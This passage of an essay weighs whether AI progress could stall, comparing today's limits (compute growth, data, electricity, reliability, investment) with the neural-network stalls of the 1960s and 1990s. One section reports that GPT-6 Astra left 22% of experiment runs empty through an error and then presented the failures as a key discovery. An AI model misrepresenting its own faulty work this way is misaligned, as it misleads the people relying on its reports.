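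That answers Sutton's point about goals, at least in subjects with a checker, but not his point about experience. What a released language model learns while working for a user normally doesn't enter any model's weights until the company trains a new model on it. Frequent retraining is a slow substitute for continual learning, though it is getting faster. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). But a general release won't include what a model learned about a particular client while working for an accountant.

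This old obstacle resembles the hidden-layer problem more than anything else on the list does. It is less dangerous to the field because systems that use workarounds are good enough to sell. Widrow's group had no workaround for the hidden-layer problem, and the machines they could build were of little use for the tasks they cared about.

### Learning from few examples

LeCun, whose digit readers were among the best products of the second boom, has become a leading critic of language models. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, far less than any machine needs. He also compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries perhaps 2 million bytes a second, which makes

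16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text holds too little information about the physical world. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", networks that learn to predict how a situation will change.

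The byte comparison is the weaker argument. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of the 10¹⁴ bytes are repetition, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. The driving example is harder to dismiss, because the teenager learns a new skill from very little practice.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something close to this. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1%. In September, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model used fewer actions than the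 human baseline on 96% of the levels.

The set-up helped. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, points out that OpenAI ran the test through an adapter that carried the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while older models in the same chart were tested without one. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Even the lowest of these scores is a very large rise in eight months.

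In March a sceptic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as proof of a basic obstacle, but by the end of the year learning an unfamiliar small game from a few dozen moves was no longer an obstacle. The foundation cautioned that a perfect score does not establish general intelligence. That is fair, because the games are tidy and their rules stay fixed. OpenAI may also have trained the model on many similar games, in which case some of the learning happened before the test.

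### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are dependable on inputs similar to their training examples but unpredictable on others. In a 1998 experiment he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. It copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, whereas a person who sees a few examples realises at once that the task is copying. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the network's last input was always 0 during training. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights from that last input never changed.

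Marcus argues that more data pushes the edge of the familiar region outwards but does not remove it. In June 2025 he cited an Apple experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. Models that reasoned step by step solved small versions but failed at around eight discs, although the method is the same for any number. Critics replied that n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs require writing out 1,023 moves without an error, and that the same models could easily write a short program to solve the puzzle at any size. Marcus responds that such a program is symbolic AI, and he has long wanted neural networks to work together with symbolic tools.

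LeCun has made a related argument with a formula. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and can't recover, the chance that n steps are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is one in a thousand, a model gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. By this reasoning, a model should almost never complete a very long proof. The formula fails for proofs written in Lean because Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model goes back and tries another. Errors therefore add time and computing power but don't ruin the proof. Marcus can fairly count Lean as one of his symbolic tools, though a neural network still has to find the steps.

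Most office work has no such checker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have helped much.

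*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra made an error that no program would catch. While running a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key discovery about the models' abilities. The leading models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

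The headline result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The best score in the October round was 65%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best model improved by 17 points in one generation.

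Ethan Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in AI's abilities no longer come from simple mistakes or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. Unreliability when nothing checks the output therefore looks like a serious weakness, but a shrinking one, whereas progress on hidden layers had stopped altogether in the early 1960s.

### How long a hundredfold increase takes

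Much of the improvement since 2012 came from computing power, so a stall could begin simply because its growth slows. If computing power grows by a factor g each year, a hundredfold increase takes

ln 100 / ln g years.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year in the early 2020s, or roughly 90-fold in three years. Growth that fast relied on rapidly rising budgets. The computing power a dollar buys improves only about 1.35-fold a year, so with flat budgets the same increase would take about 15 years.

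Current budgets suggest something in between. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the analyst firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies in America and China to spend $957 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. Multiplying the growth in spending by 1.35 gives a rough growth rate for the computing power these companies buy each year.

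| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs of the early 2020s | 4.5 times | 3 |
| Spending rises 106% a year, as in 2026 | 2.8 times | 4.5 |
| Spending rises 60% a year, as forecast for 2027 | 2.2 times | 6 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.35 times | 15 |
| Spending halves once, then stays flat | 1.35 times, after the cut | 18 |

A single company can exceed these rates for a while by devoting more of its machines to one training run. But some of the money goes to buildings, and some may go to higher prices for the same parts.

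Computing power can't grow a hundredfold in six years, because spending can't keep growing by 60% a year for that long. At that rate, the nine companies' annual spending would rise from $957 billion to about $16 trillion, more than an eighth of what the whole world now produces. If their spending instead levels off at $3 trillion a year, about three times the present amount, each dollar must buy 32 times as much computing to reach the hundredfold increase, which would take between 11 and 12 years. Computing power will therefore almost certainly grow more slowly in the 2030s than it has in the 2020s, even if nobody loses faith in AI.

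### Electricity, chips and text

Physical limits could slow the growth of training runs before the money runs out. The most thorough public estimate is still from 2024, when Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated that a training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, some 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. They found that electricity and the supply of advanced chips were the tightest constraints. A run of that size would draw about 6 gigawatts, as much as half a dozen large nuclear reactors produce. Because the estimate predates the budgets of 2026, it is more reliable on which limits come first than on the exact scale at which they apply.

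Text is scarcer than either. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimated in 2024 that the public internet has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text (a token is a word or part of a word). They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. A standard rule for dividing computation between a bigger network and more text is to use ten times the text for a hundred times the computation. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a hundredfold increase in computation from there would require 360 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock.

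Developers who run short of data can have a model produce its own practice problems and learn from the ones it gets right, as TD-Gammon did by playing against itself. LeCun's group didn't have this option when it was short of labelled digits. The method works when a program can check the answers, but much less well for tasks like choosing a research project or designing a clear chart. The shortage of data that held back object recognition in the 1990s could therefore return for the kind of work on which models did worst in Epoch's tests.

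### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster research could make up for slower growth in computing power. If budgets stayed flat, better algorithms and data would have to make training 3.3 times as efficient each year to maintain the old annual rate of 4.5. That is within the range Ho guessed for recent years, so AI systems that do research would not need to make extraordinary advances.

Google has made two statements about whether AI is speeding up AI research, and they seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stated that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI was automating some components while people stayed involved. Decrypt reported that the company's internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In an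 interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

The statements can be reconciled. The News International reports that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes made mostly with AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Speeding up one part of a job also has a limited effect on the total time. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% of the original time.

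The effect can be small. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1% (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), which implies that the part had taken up only about 5% of that time. Faisal also warns that "recursive self-improvement" was the Financial Times's summary of the November interview, and that Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the benefit.

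Both statements came from people with an interest in the answer. A finding of rapid acceleration could have obliged Google to adopt stricter safeguards under its own rules, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking a month after investors had reacted badly to the company's spending. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a more systematic assessment. The evidence so far suggests that AI is useful for programming but could not yet keep the field advancing through a shortage of computing power. Such a shortage would also slow the search for better algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues warned.

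### Rivals

Around 2000, a researcher who gave up on neural networks could switch to the support vector machine (SVM), which was simpler and about as accurate. Researchers have no comparable alternative in 2026. The approaches that LeCun and Sutton favour also rely on neural networks trained by backpropagation. If world models or learning from experience displaced language models, particular companies and products would lose out, but neural networks would remain the dominant method.

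The family has also grown to include new designs. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", meaning that it passes signals through some of its layers more than once. This departs from the strictly one-way flow of earlier Transformers, yet nobody treats it as a different method.

A truly different rival to neural networks would be hard to notice. Hooker's hardware lottery now favours neural networks, and this matters more now that budgets are larger. A method that ran badly on GPUs would look mediocre in every test, just as neural networks did on the machines of 1990. So the absence of a visible rival is good evidence that none will displace neural networks within a year or two, but weaker evidence that none will within twenty.

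### Investors as funders

Rosenblatt depended on one Navy office with small budgets. Today's funders are far richer, but a few of them supply most of the money. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). That is about three-quarters of TrendForce's total for nine companies. ARPA supplied about the same share of American AI funding in the decade after 1964. Relying on four rival companies is safer than relying on one agency, but the four sell to the same markets and could lose confidence together.

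A warning sign came in the autumn, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported quarterly capital spending of $51.4 billion, more than the $42.3 billion of cash its operations generated, according to EconoTimes's *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). On 29 October the shares had their worst day on record, according to The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). Brittany Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, put the loss in market value at almost half a trillion dollars.

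The situation could get worse, because spending is running ahead of returns. The rating agency S&P expects six large cloud companies to spend more than they take in during both 2026 and 2027, and not to recover until 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). They would need lenders and shareholders to stay patient for about three years. Funders may not wait that long, as DARPA's 1988 programme allowed only 28 months.

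Paying customers are the main protection against another stall, and Rosenblatt had none. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in a year, according to the same results that frightened investors. It is uncertain whether customers will keep paying for the strongest models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, agrees that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5, and recommends it for long or difficult work. A company can do well selling older models, but those sales can't easily justify a trillion-dollar building programme.

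Of the five causes, a withdrawal of money is the most likely to return within a few years, but it would do less immediate damage than it did to Rosenblatt. Suppose the computing power bought each year has been growing 2.8-fold, and spending now halves. The smaller budget would still buy two-thirds as much computing power as the year before, because chips have improved, and the total in service would rise by about 40% in the next year. Existing machines would keep training models as long as their owners could pay for the electricity.

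### Working without a theory

In 1988 Craig Fields of DARPA had to bet on large networks without a theory of how they would behave. Developers today have something better than a hunch, though it still isn't a theory. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's prediction error falls as training computation C grows, and found that it was roughly proportional to

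C^(−0.05).

Using a hundred times as much computation lowers the error by about a fifth. This relationship held over many orders of magnitude, which gave companies a reason to pay in advance for the next increase in computation.

Nobody can work out from first principles where this curve must end. It predicts a model's average error on text, not what the model will be able to do, so it could not be used to foresee that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise sharply within months. Vapnik would probably still win the bet that there is no satisfactory theory of why big networks succeed.

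Weak theory did little harm by itself in either stall. It mattered in the 1990s because the SVM offered both theoretical guarantees and competitive results, which no current rival to deep learning does. The danger now is that any warning would come late, because companies order power stations and chip factories years in advance, based on a pattern that could change without anyone knowing why.

### Signs of a stall

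A fall in investment and a halt in capability are separate events with different warning signs, and either could come first. In the early 1960s, results stopped improving before funding fell. Around 2000, the most ambitious researchers left the field while the error rate on MNIST was still falling.

| Sign | What it would indicate | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies cut their spending plans | Fall in investment | Plans still rising |
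| Spending exceeds cash from operations for several years | Investment at risk | True of Alphabet's latest quarter, and forecast for six companies |
| Customers settle for older or cheaper models | Investment at risk | Beginning for routine tasks |
| New leading models from several companies fail to raise broad measures | Halt in capability | No sign |
| Larger training runs miss their predicted error | Halt in capability | Companies rarely publish this |
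| Scores on work without a checker stay flat for a year | Halt in capability | Best score at Epoch apparently rising |

Share prices belong in neither half of the table. Alphabet's fall reflected weak advertising revenue as well as AI spending, and it came in the same weeks as the rapid run of Gemini 4 releases. A crash in share prices would reduce investment only when companies cancelled orders, and even then data centres already under construction would keep adding computing power for a year or two. Capability could therefore keep improving well into a financial slump, and people might wrongly conclude that investment had never mattered.

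A single test is a poor way to detect a stall, because models eventually score close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so that test can no longer show whether models are improving. Broad measures work better. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on Epoch's combined index of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. A two-point difference between models from different companies means little. A year in which no company's new model beat the previous best would be much stronger evidence of a stall, especially if the companies had trained those models with several times the computation.

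Independent testing also matters, because developers have an incentive to describe a disappointing model as a step forward. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the few independent testers with early access to leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the pace of development as extraordinary. If AISI later reported a slowdown, that would be stronger evidence of a stall than a quarter with few product launches.

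Progress might also stop in only some areas. Models could keep getting better at proving theorems and writing software, where automatic checkers can grade unlimited practice problems, while their judgement on open-ended work stopped improving. Mathematicians would see no stall, but a company that had built data centres expecting to automate office work would be in serious trouble.
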